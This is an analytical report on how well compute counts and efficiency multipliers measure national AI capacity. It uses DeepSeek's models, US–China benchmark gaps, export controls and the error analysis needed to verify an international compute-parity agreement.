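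The models also differ in capability, so the ratio of their compute alone does not give an efficiency multiplier. In DeepSeek's tests, V3 beat Llama 3.1 405B by 75.9 to 73.3 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, and by 90.2 to 73.8 on a set of mathematics problems. The much larger lead in mathematics may be due to distillation from R1, and the compute count excludes R1's training.

The difference in quality matters more for GPT-4. Meta tested an updated version from January 2024, which scored 64.8 on MMLU-Pro, well below both newer models. DeepSeek could presumably have matched the original GPT-4 with less compute than it used for V3, so the factor of 6 is too low. If V3's better results were worth a threefold increase in GPT-4's training compute, the multiplier would be 18 and the yearly rate about 5×. If they were worth a tenfold increase, the multiplier would be 60 and the rate about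 10×, which is Ho's central judgement for all of training. The right adjustment depends on which measure of performance is used.

Even a perfect measure would leave some ambiguity, because DeepSeek wasn't trying only to minimize training compute. V3 was trained on 400 tokens per active parameter, compared with about 39 for Llama. Training a small model for this long improves it without making it more expensive to run, but a version of V3 designed only to minimize training compute might have reached the same performance with fewer FLOP.

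Amodei makes a third comparison, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o, using cost instead of FLOP. He guesses that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about 4× a year, so by the end of 2024 a model as good as these two should have cost a quarter to a third as much to train. He considers V3 worse than them by about a factor of 2 in compute, so a model of V3's quality should have cost about an eighth as much. In his view, V3 was "on-trend at best and probably not even that".

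As a rough check, if Anthropic's "a few" tens of millions means $20 million to $40 million, Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost 3.6 to 7.2 times as much as V3, somewhat less than the predicted 8. But that prediction assumes a gap of about a year, and Amodei elsewhere calls V3 comparable to American models seven to ten months older. Over that shorter period, his trend and his factor of 2 together give a ratio of 4.5 to 6.3, which is within the range. By this standard, V3 looks neither ahead of the trend nor clearly behind it.

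Amodei's factor of 2 is a judgement that he considers generous to DeepSeek. He runs a competitor of DeepSeek and was arguing for stricter export controls. In DeepSeek's tests, V3 scored lower than an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on hard science questions (59.1 against 65.0) and on repairing real software (42.0 against 50.8), but much higher in mathematics (90.2 against 78.3) and in programming contests. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI whom *DeepSeek v3* quotes, thought it looked stronger than Llama for about 11 times less compute, but he wanted to see how well it performed outside the benchmarks. The commenter in *artemium's shortform* expected V3 to beat a 70-billion-parameter Llama but would have been shocked if a model with 37 billion active parameters really matched Claude.

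Patel and colleagues reach a similar conclusion to Amodei's. They note that V3 beats GPT-4o, but that GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and the cost of a given capability normally falls over time. They still credit DeepSeek with being the first to reach this combination of cost and capability. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* rates V3 as extremely good per FLOP compared with its peers. This is compatible with the sceptics' view, because a per-FLOP comparison needs a published FLOP figure. Meta published one, while OpenAI and Anthropic did not, so the easiest comparison was with Meta, which had passed up the largest known compute saving.

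The leading American laboratories are the better reference for comparing states. Halving the cost ratio of 3.6 to 7.2, to allow for V3's lower quality, gives DeepSeek a multiplier of 1.8 to 3.6 relative to the methods behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If Anthropic's methods improved at 4× a year, they would have improved by a factor of 2.2 to 3.2 in the seven to ten months between the models. On these numbers, DeepSeek had roughly caught up with American efficiency but had no clear lead. Using Llama as the reference would have given China an elevenfold advantage. The estimate is crude because it relies on Amodei's judgements and on dollar costs from two companies that may have paid different prices for a chip-hour.

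### Whether the hardware was as stated

Some readers doubted DeepSeek's figures altogether. Amodei takes the $6 million at face value but notes that outsiders can verify only part of it. They can count the published model's parameters but can't check how many tokens it was trained on. If DeepSeek had used 30 trillion tokens, training V3 would have taken 6.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and Llama would have used 5.7 times as much compute as V3 instead of 11.5 times. At the reported speed, DeepSeek would have had to hide another 2.7 million chip-hours.

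The technical details give some indirect support to the claim that DeepSeek used H800s. A company with unrestricted H100 chips would have had much less reason to limit its router to four servers or to avoid tensor parallelism, a way of splitting a layer across chips that depends on fast links. Zhao and colleagues attribute both decisions to the H800's reduced bandwidth. DeepSeek has also released some of the software it wrote to manage communication between the chips. None of this rules out a larger or longer run, but inventing such an account would have taken great care.

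The more serious dispute is about how many other chips DeepSeek had. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis believe it had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips. They count about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, and describe orders for many more H20s, a slower chip that Nvidia designed for China. High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created DeepSeek, shares these chips and uses some of them for trading. High-Flyer also bought 10,000 older A100s in 2021, before any export restrictions. Patel and colleagues estimate that the servers cost about $1.6 billion in total and $944 million to operate.

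Amodei's figure of 50,000 chips comes from the same SemiAnalysis estimate, so his essay doesn't confirm it. He adds that the United States has banned exports of the H100 to China since the chip came out, so any that DeepSeek had were probably smuggled. Nvidia called DeepSeek's work "fully export control compliant".

DeepSeek's account of V3 covers a single cluster of 2,048 chips, so it is consistent with the company having 50,000 in total. But V3 would then have used only a small share of the company's compute. The 20,000 H800s and H100s alone could supply about 175 million chip-hours in a year, and V3 used 2.8 million, or 1.6 percent. Denain and Wu found that final training runs took 10 to 23 percent of research compute spending at three other developers. Either DeepSeek used a very large share of its chips for experiments, customers and its parent's trading, or it had them for only part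 of the year, or SemiAnalysis's estimate is too high. Patel and colleagues also suspect that DeepSeek trained V3 partly on the outputs of OpenAI's models, in which case some of the compute behind V3 was American.

### What V3 implies about chip controls

Critics of American export controls saw V3 as proof that the controls had failed. The United States had restricted chip exports to hold back Chinese AI, yet DeepSeek had come close to the frontier with about 2,000 deliberately weakened chips. Some critics even argued that the shortage of chips had forced DeepSeek to become more efficient.

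Amodei disputes both points. He argues that the controls were meant to prevent China from assembling millions of chips, not to keep out a few tens of thousands, and that smugglers can hide a billion dollars' worth of trade but not a hundred billion. He guesses that DeepSeek's stock of chips was within a factor of two or three of what the major American AI companies had, so a strong model should not have been surprising. He does not think efficiency gains weaken the case for the controls, because American companies will adopt the same methods and apply them to far more hardware.

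His claim that the controls were not the main reason for DeepSeek's innovations is only partly convincing. Zhao and colleagues describe the limited routing and much of the communication scheduling as direct responses to the H800's slow links. They report that their network design could have connected 16,384 chips, but that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the cluster to just over two thousand. Scarcity did shape the engineering, but the routing and scheduling mostly recovered speed that the controls had taken away. The large reduction in FLOP came from mixture of experts, which Google and others had developed without any shortage of chips.

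V3 is also weak evidence about the controls in force when DeepSeek trained it. The United States allowed exports of the H800 until October 2023, so before then DeepSeek could have legally bought all the chips it declared. Patel and colleagues consider this delay in restricting the chip the main reason DeepSeek could build up such a large stock. Stricter rules don't remove chips already delivered, and 2,048 H800s were enough to train V3 in under two months.

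## When input counts understate or overstate what a state can build

Since V3's release, several Chinese developers have built strong models with less compute than their American rivals, and government testers have measured how far these models trail American ones. Input counts can also overstate capacity, as when very large training runs at American laboratories produced disappointing models.

### Chinese models after V3

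In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that R1's training took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and gives a speculative guess of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for o1, the OpenAI model it followed. By the end of the year, DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-V3.2* that its newest model performed about as well as GPT-5 on reasoning benchmarks. Outsiders estimate that training this model took 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, only slightly more than V3.

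DeepSeek's next technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes two models. V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters and trained on 33 trillion tokens, which by the rule of thumb takes 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. V4-Flash has 13 billion active parameters and trained on 32 trillion tokens, which takes 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than V3. These counts cover only pretraining. A full count would be higher, because DeepSeek then trained separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics and coding and distilled them into one model. DeepSeek estimates that V4-Pro's reasoning is three to six months behind the frontier.

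Developers choose which results to publish, so outside tests are better evidence. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested V4-Pro on nine benchmarks and concluded that it was about eight months behind the frontier. The table gives six of the results.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (SMT 2025) | 99% | 94% | 96% |
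| PhD-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Repairing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Translating programs between languages (PortBench) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Abstract reasoning (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Cybersecurity exercises (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 46% | 32% |

By DeepSeek's own results, V4-Pro was about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. V4-Pro did especially badly on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, the two tests whose questions are not public. CAISI also put all the models on one scale, on which every 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4-Pro 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were more than twelve times as high.

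CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, which reduces the room for bias, but it belongs to one of the two governments in the comparison. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests there may be a political agenda and notes that the gap looks roughly constant on the independent Artificial Analysis index, whereas CAISI's chart shows it widening.

Other estimates of the lag are somewhat shorter. Epoch AI's capabilities index shows Chinese models trailing American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, a model from Z.ai, comparable to closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the institute had put the gap at six to ten months. But the institute tested only cyber skills,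 such as finding security flaws and carrying out attacks, according to Dagens PS's *Kinas AI-utvecklare knappar in*. Those skills are improving so fast that a short lag can still mean a wide gap in scores.

The summer of 2026 brought the strongest Chinese results so far. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 matched models like Claude Opus 4.8 at agentic work, meaning long tasks that a model does by itself. Weeks later, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which became the first Chinese model to top a widely watched coding leaderboard. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 found that Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Kimi K3 came third on the Artificial Analysis index, behind GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.

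In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. In November, Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) warned of a lag of up to nine months. China Daily is a state newspaper, but the two figures could both be accurate. A gap in percent depends almost entirely on the choice of tests. In CAISI's tests, V4-Pro was within 3 points of GPT-5.5 on every mathematics benchmark and 34 points behind on PortBench.

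All these comparisons also leave out unreleased models. Axios reported in June that the Trump administration was still debating how to release Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. When the leading state holds back its best models, the measured gap is smaller than the gap in what the two states can build.

### Large runs with little to show for them

OpenAI's GPT-5 came out six months after GPT-4.5, outperformed it on many useful tasks and very likely took less compute to train. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) traces this to the reasoning techniques that appeared in late 2024. Until then, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Ho and Berg's rough estimate is that the new techniques let developers cut pretraining compute about tenfold and still get the same performance.

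Suppose, using illustrative figures, that GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. If OpenAI had used the $2 million better, it could have reached the same capability with $20 million of pretraining, cutting the total from $202 million to $22 million.

OpenAI could also have applied the new techniques to GPT-4.5 itself. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, experimental compute and training data, since competitors were pressing it to release something quickly. GPT-4.5 had been a disappointment. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

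OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, and it probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. An inspector who compared only the two models' final training runs would have wrongly concluded that the company was shrinking in 2025.

Other developers trained very large models that did not lead the field. Epoch AI thinks xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size, and guesses the same of Doubao Pro, from the Chinese company ByteDance. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth did not clearly outperform the best rival models either. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute. Over the same period, the largest runs were growing about 5× a year, or more than 50× in total.

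An estimate of a state's capacity based on its largest training run can be too high or too low. Counting chips avoids the problem of badly planned runs but can miss rented compute. According to ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO*, MiniMax disclosed before its stock market listing that it has no training clusters. It rents its compute, so a register of the chips that Chinese companies own would miss it.

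### What efficiency gives to each side

Cheaper training helps a state with few chips catch up, and it also helps the state with many chips go further. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, call the first of these the access effect and the second the performance effect. In their model, performance depends on spending in two steps:

performance = f_a(f_h(spending))

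The function f_h converts dollars into computing operations and improves with better chips. f_a converts those operations into performance and improves with better algorithms. When either function improves, a developer needs less money to reach a given performance (the access effect) and gets more performance for a given budget (the performance effect). The cost of training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. That allowed a student to train one, but a company with $1,000 could by then train a much better model.

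DeepSeek's V4 release shows both effects. In DeepSeek's tests, the V4-Flash base model beats the V3.2 base model on most benchmarks, with an estimated two thirds or so of the compute. V4-Pro, trained with similar methods and about four times as much compute as V4-Flash, is stronger still. A developer with ten times DeepSeek's budget could presumably use the published methods to build a model stronger than either.

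By the same reasoning, a large gap in compute can produce a short delay. If one state has R times as much effective compute as another, and both totals grow by a factor g each year, the follower reaches any given level ln R / ln g years after the leader. If R is 10, budgets are fixed and efficiency improves 3× a year, the delay is about two years. If both budgets also grow 5× a year, g is 15 and the delay is 10 months. If budgets grow at that rate but efficiency improves 10× a year, g is 50 and the delay is 7 months, the same as Epoch AI's average delay for China.

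The growth rates are uncertain, so the match may be partly luck. But the calculation assumes that the two states are equally efficient at any given date, so China could lag by about seven months with a tenth of its rival's compute and no better methods.

Pilz and colleagues first assume that budgets stay constant, that every developer benefits equally from new methods and that each has only the models it trains itself. The first two assumptions understate the leaders' advantage, because leaders have raised their spending faster than others and increasingly keep their discoveries secret. Followers, however, have more capacity than the third assumption implies, since they can use released models, buy access to closed ones or steal them.

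Followers can also catch up if performance on a task has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99 percent accurate since the early 2000s, so extra compute no longer helps. But in direct competition, even a small lead can matter a great deal. Pilz and colleagues give the example of algorithmic trading, and a contest between two states' cyber forces would probably be similar. A seven-month gap between rival states could therefore matter far more in some uses than in others.

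### Whether skill can make up for a tenfold gap

American companies currently have much more compute than Chinese ones. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on training and research compute in 2025. Anthropic's compute spending was over ten times that of MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) combined. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

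A laboratory with a tenth of its rival's compute could invent better methods, copy its rival's methods or train on its rival's outputs. *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that each of these narrows the gap only if it helps that laboratory more than its rival.

Invention probably doesn't let a state with little compute build more than its input counts suggest. Scarcity does push researchers to try risky ideas that save compute, and DeepSeek has had several successes. But testing whether an idea works at scale takes compute, some of the best methods help most in large training runs, and rich laboratories can outbid others for researchers. OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for living costs.

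Copying can be quick. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. But rich laboratories also copy, especially from open models, and a copier still needs perhaps three months for a new training run while the leader moves on. Epoch AI thinks distillation helps followers most and may cut the compute they need severalfold, though probably not tenfold. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* doesn't treat distillation as the major factor and calls it puzzling that American companies can't pull away despite their commanding lead in resources.

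Chinese developers themselves complain about a shortage of chips. DeepSeek's chief executive said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", as Sanderson and colleagues report. Tang Jie of Zhipu said more recently that the gap with the United States may be widening. Executives who want export controls lifted have a reason to stress the shortage, but Tang's remark was unlikely to help his own company's image.

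DeepSeek has also acted on this view. It blamed V3.2's limited world knowledge on too little training compute and announced that it would scale up pretraining. V4-Pro used about 2.6 times as much compute. DeepSeek reports that V4-Pro significantly narrowed the gap with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on knowledge tests but did not close it. The smaller V4-Flash does worse than V4-Pro on knowledge but nearly matches it on reasoning when it can write longer answers. Better data may account for some of the improvement, but the pattern fits DeepSeek's explanation.

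The record fits the view that compute predicts which state leads. Every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's index since 2023 has been American. But this compares only two countries, which also differ in money, talent and access to each other's work. Within the United States, the company with the largest training run has often not had the best model. Compute seems to predict large differences between states better than small differences between laboratories.

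### Whether small budgets catch up with large ones

There is a theoretical case that even a large lead in compute will eventually stop mattering. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compare a "meek" developer, who spends $1,000 on a training run every year, with a leader who also starts at $1,000 but spends 3.57 times as much each year. Both benefit equally from better chips (1.4× a year) and better algorithms (2.8× a year). The loss of both follows the same curve, where C is effective compute:

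L(C) = 1.7 + 1070 · C^(−0.155)

At the start, $1,000 buys about 10²⁰ FLOP. The meek developer's effective compute then grows about 3.9× a year and the leader's 14×.

| Years after the start | Leader's spending relative to the meek developer's | Difference in loss | Ratio of the two losses above the floor of 1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6× | 0.12 | 1.2 |
| 3.3 | 70× | 0.20 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 336,000× | 0.09 | 7.2 |

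The difference in loss peaks after 3.3 years and then shrinks, although the leader's advantage in spending keeps growing. As both models approach the floor, the leader's extra compute lowers its loss by less and less. With the smaller exponent from the 2020 scaling study, the difference peaks after about ten years. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson conclude that capital alone may not give any company or country a lasting lead, and that controls on compute may not keep advanced capabilities from spreading.

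Whether the gap between the two models narrows or widens depends on the measure, as the last column of the table shows. The absolute difference in loss falls by more than half between the peak and year ten, but the ratio of the losses above the floor rises from 1.9 to 7.2. The two models converge if what matters is the share of text that a model predicts well, but the leader pulls further ahead if the hardest capabilities depend on the last small reductions in loss.

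Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson acknowledge that a language model can learn arithmetic with hardly any change in its average loss, because very few words in ordinary text require arithmetic. They also expect the leader to keep its advantage longer on tasks that need several correct answers in a row. In competitive games, where players seek out situations their opponents do not know, they note that the leader might keep widening its lead. Their own model assumes a fixed body of text to predict, and they are unsure whether it holds for reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which now account for much of the progress.

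The assumption that better algorithms help both developers equally is also doubtful. In Gundlach's later ablation study, efficiency improved about 2.1× a year for developers at the compute frontier but only 1.3× for one with a small fixed budget. Putting those rates into the model raises the difference in loss at year ten from 0.09 to about 0.31. This correction is rough because the 1.3× comes from training runs far smaller than $1,000 would buy.

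The evidence from real models is mixed. Models that cost between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens have been catching up with the best models on MMLU-Pro, as the theory predicts. But the price reflects the cost of running a model, and many cheap models come from companies that spend heavily on training. To compare training budgets, Gundlach and colleagues had to use parameter count as a stand-in for compute. The gap appeared constant or growing, but they call the result inconclusive.

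Even if the model is right, it is of little use for judging rival states in the near future, because it compares a superpower's budget with a hobbyist's and predicts convergence over many years. China's laboratories are much closer to the leaders than the hobbyist is, and an agreement between two governments would have to work while the leader's advantage still matters.

### Three claims about DeepSeek

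People use DeepSeek's success to support three claims of very different strength. The most modest is that a cap set in FLOP would have missed its models. This is true of a cap at 10²⁵ FLOP, the level at which EU rules single out large models, and of one at 10²⁶ FLOP, the level used in American policy. V3, R1 and V3.2 fall well below both. V4-Pro is 3 percent below 10²⁵ by the rule of thumb, and would probably exceed it if attention and post-training were counted. A cap of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP would have caught all four models but missed V4-Flash, which DeepSeek says has a better base model than V3.2.

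As methods improve, a fixed compute cap fails to keep existing capabilities from spreading, but it could do better at slowing the appearance of new ones. By outside estimates, a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP on both states would have prohibited GPT-4, and it would also have prohibited o1 if Epoch AI's guess is right. DeepSeek would then have had neither model to learn from, and it is unclear how soon it would have built R1 without them.

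A state with less compute can match the leader in some areas. Chinese models have matched American ones on mathematics and some coding tests, and Kimi K3 was close to the top of a broad index. On wider sets of tests, Chinese models have trailed American ones by four to eight months. No Chinese model has led Epoch AI's index since 2023, and Chinese developers have been able to learn from American models and publications throughout. Their record is good evidence that a state with less compute can follow closely, but much weaker evidence that it could lead.

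Little evidence supports the strongest claim, that compute does not matter. GPT-5 and Grok 3 show that the size of a single training run poorly predicts a model's quality. But OpenAI was increasing its total research compute even as it used less to train GPT-5, and DeepSeek used almost three times as much pretraining compute for V4-Pro as for V3, even though both companies had unusually efficient methods.

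## How errors in the multiplier change a ratio between two states

An agreement to hold State A and State B to a fixed balance of effective compute would depend on one fraction, the parity ratio:

parity ratio = (multiplier A × compute A) / (multiplier B × compute B)

The ratio of two states' effective compute is the ratio of their raw compute times the ratio of their multipliers, so an error in either multiplier distorts the result by the same factor. If inspectors put State B's multiplier at 3 when it is really 6, they will overstate State A's advantage by a factor of two, even if they count the chips correctly. The four examples below use invented figures for both states.

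### Both states use the same methods

Suppose State A trains with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and State B with 10²⁶ FLOP, and both use the same published methods. If the multiplier is 3, their effective compute is 6 × 10²⁶ and 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a ratio of 2:1. The ratio is the same if the multiplier is 300, because the multiplier cancels. Negotiators can therefore compare raw compute without settling whether efficiency improves 3× or 60× a year.

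The multiplier must also be the same at both states' scales. This seems nearly true for most improvements since 2017. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* fits an exponent of 0.093 to a modern Transformer and 0.089 to one with the older components, so the two curves are almost parallel. With the older Transformer as the reference, a raw ratio of 2:1 becomes about 2.06:1. This error is smaller than the error from different conventions for counting FLOP.

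Real rivals are only partly in this position. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek publish many of their methods, while the leading American laboratories publish few. The American laboratories can adopt whatever DeepSeek describes, so their multiplier should be at least as high as the published methods allow. How much higher it is depends on their unpublished methods.

### One state has a private lead

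Suppose the two governments have agreed on a raw ratio of 2:1 in State A's favour, but State B's laboratories are secretly six months ahead in their methods. If efficiency improves by a factor g each year, that lead multiplies State B's effective compute by the square root of g. The table uses three of the yearly rates estimated from released models.

| Yearly progress | Value of a six-month lead | True ratio, A to B | Lead that would cancel State A's advantage |
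|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 1.7× | 1.15:1 | 7.6 months |
| 10× | 3.2× | 0.63:1 | 3.6 months |
| 60× | 7.7× | 0.26:1 | 2 months |

At the slowest rate, State A keeps a slight advantage. At 10× a year State B is ahead by 1.6 to 1, and at 60× by almost 4 to 1, although both governments' inspectors would still report 2:1 in State A's favor. The last row probably exaggerates the danger, because 60× is an estimate of catch-up progress and includes models that learned from stronger ones, which a frontier laboratory can't do. But the gap between two laboratories can exceed six months of average progress. By Epoch AI's figures, GPT-5 performed about as well as Grok 4 with about a fifth of the training compute, which at 10× a year is a lead of about eight months.

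Even if State B let inspectors try its new method in a small experiment, they could overestimate or underestimate its benefit at large scale. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many improvements look good in small runs but disappoint in large ones. Forethought describes the opposite case, a method that gives a 3× gain today and a 100× gain once developers have far more compute. Gundlach and colleagues add that some methods might do worse than the old ones at small scale but better at large scale.

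Forethought also gives a reason to think that the biggest secrets would not last. If nobody had discovered the Transformer until 2026, even a badly built one might now be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, and a good one would be 1,000 times as efficient. A rival with plenty of compute would very likely notice the improvement. This argument is weaker for an advantage that comes from private data or dozens of small improvements, because no single discovery would reveal it.

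### Both multipliers are uncertain

In the third example, inspectors have estimated each state's multiplier to within a factor of 3. This is one standard deviation, so there is roughly a two-thirds chance that the true value lies between a third of the estimate and three times the estimate. Errors that multiply become errors that add when they are expressed as logarithms. If the two are independent, the standard deviation of the ratio is

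√2 × ln 3 ≈ 1.55

which corresponds to a factor of about 4.7. The 95 percent range extends 1.96 standard deviations each way, or a factor of about 21. If the inspectors report a ratio of 2:1, the truth could therefore be anything from 42:1 in State A's favour to more than 10:1 in State B's.

A factor of 3 is not an especially pessimistic assumption. In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho gives an 80 percent chance that efficiency improves between 2× and 50× a year. That interval corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3.5× for a single year of progress across the whole field. Errors in the FLOP counts matter much less. Adding an independent 30 percent error to each state's raw compute would raise the error in the ratio only from a factor of 4.7 to 4.9, so there is little point in refining the counts while the multipliers remain this uncertain.

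The range narrows if the two errors are correlated. Inspectors who use the same tests and fitted curve for both states will tend to make the same mistakes about both, and those mistakes cancel in the ratio. With a correlation of 0.9, the standard deviation of the ratio falls to a factor of 1.6 and the 95 percent range to a factor of 2.6. But using the same procedure helps only if it produces similar errors for both states, which is doubtful when one of them uses methods the inspectors have never seen.

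### The reference method and the index-number problem

In the last example, nobody makes an error. State A has 20 times as much training compute as State B, and both train ordinary modern Transformers. Their negotiators measure efficiency against the LSTM. State A trains at a larger scale, where the Transformer's advantage is greater, so its multiplier is 29 and State B's is 7.9, the two values from the scaling experiments. The effective ratio is 20 × 29 / 7.9, or about 73:1. If the negotiators instead use a current method that gives both states the same gain as the reference, the ratio stays at 20:1.

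The figure of 73 is rough because the two measured multipliers come from training runs somewhat more than 20-fold apart. The fitted curves give about 64:1 for a raw ratio of exactly 20:1. Either way, the choice of reference more than triples State A's apparent lead, even though the models are the same.

Economists have the same difficulty when they compare the output of two countries. They need prices to add up tractors and wheat, and the result depends on whose prices they use. *A Critique of CIA Estimates of Soviet Performance from the Gerschenkron Perspective* (Dikhanov, 1999) describes the Gerschenkron effect, named after the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron. A country's output looks larger relative to another's when measured in the other country's prices than in its own, because each country tends to make more of the goods that are cheap at home, and these are often more expensive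 abroad.

The Soviet statistical agency, Goskomstat, put Soviet output in 1987 at 58 percent of American output, using American prices. The CIA put it at 53 percent, using the Fisher index, which is the geometric mean of the results in the two countries' prices. Dikhanov calculates that Goskomstat's figure would have been about 45.5 percent on the Fisher index, lower than the CIA's, and about 36 percent in Soviet prices. He had to take the adjustment from a comparison between the Soviet Union and Austria, and he suspects that the true difference was larger.

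Comparisons over time have the same problem. Gerschenkron found that American machinery output grew more than fifteenfold between 1899 and 1939 in 1899 prices, but only doubled in 1939 prices. The gap can be large even over ten years. From 1977 to 1987, American manufacturing grew 4.7 percent a year in 1977 prices and 1.6 percent in 1987 prices. AI changes so fast that a reference method would presumably go out of date much sooner than these prices did.

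The reference method in effective compute plays the same role as the prices in Gerschenkron's rule. Suppose State A trains Transformers, State B still trains LSTMs, and each uses 10¹⁷ FLOP. By the fitted curves of Gundlach and colleagues, State A's effective compute is about 14 times State B's if the Transformer is the reference and about 37 times if the LSTM is. State A's lead looks larger when its rival's method is the reference, as the rule would predict. But the rule doesn't always hold for effective compute. Whichever state is ahead, its lead looks larger when the reference is the method that gains less from additional compute, which here is the LSTM. If State B had so much compute that its LSTMs were the better models, its lead would look larger with its own method as the reference, contrary to the rule.

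A neutral reference would not remove the problem. The World Bank's *Calculating and publishing additive ICP results* points out that the bias also arises when statisticians value every country's output in one set of international prices, because this overvalues a country whose own prices differ from the common set. Taking an average does not help much either. The geometric mean of 73 and 20 is 38, but no reference method in the example gives 38:1, and such a ratio would be hard to interpret. Gerschenkron objected to averaging his two machinery indexes for the same reason. Dikhanov advises using the same prices and formula for both countries, which for effective compute would mean applying one reference method to both states and stating which one it was. This makes the comparison consistent, but the negotiators still have to choose the reference, and each side can work out beforehand which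 choice favours it.

### How large an imbalance would matter

Whether any of these errors is tolerable depends on how much a given imbalance matters. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, says that a judgement about adequate verification must take into account the capability of the monitoring system, the significance of a possible violation and the level of risk a government will accept.

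In the study, whether each side keeps to a treaty depends on the chance of being caught cheating, the penalty and the reward. If the penalty is severe and cheating would gain nothing of value, even a fairly low chance of being caught will deter it.

An imbalance in effective compute between two states can be expressed roughly as a delay in months. The table below calculates this delay with the earlier formula, assuming that effective compute grows 15× or 50× a year. The last column expresses the same imbalance as a share of the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the benchmark scale of Ho, Denain and colleagues.

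| Imbalance in effective compute | Delay at 15× a year | Delay at 50× a year | Share of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 3 months | 2 months | 11% |
| 4.7× | 7 months | 5 months | 25% |
| 10× | 10 months | 7 months | 37% |
| 21× | 13 months | 9 months | 49% |

A twofold imbalance is small by these measures. It might decide a contest between otherwise equal cyber forces, but it seems unlikely to give one state lasting power over the other. A tenfold imbalance is closer to the compute gap that people now describe between American and Chinese developers, and the Chinese developers have stayed within a year of the American ones. Negotiators worried about a decisive lead would therefore have more reason to look for tenfold imbalances than twofold ones. The delay that a given ratio causes shrinks as growth speeds up and lengthens as it slows, so a treaty that froze both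 states' compute would make the same ratio matter for longer.

### False alarms and missed breaches

Inspectors can mistakenly accuse a state that has kept to the limit (a false alarm) or clear one that has not (a missed breach). With a given level of error, they can reduce either kind of mistake only by accepting more of the other.

Suppose an agreement limits State A to twice State B's effective compute. If inspectors object whenever their estimate is above 2:1, they will accuse State A half the time when it is exactly at the limit. To reduce this to 5 percent, they have to set a higher threshold for objecting. The next table shows that threshold for several levels of error, and the share of real breaches inspectors would then miss. These figures hold if the two states' errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

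| Error in each multiplier (one standard deviation) | Reading that triggers an accusation | Missed if the true ratio is 4:1 | Missed if the true ratio is 20:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 3 | 26:1 | 88% | 56% |
| Factor of 2 | 10:1 | 83% | 24% |
| Factor of 1.5 | 5:1 | 67% | 1% |
| Factor of 1.2 | 3:1 | 15% | under 1% |

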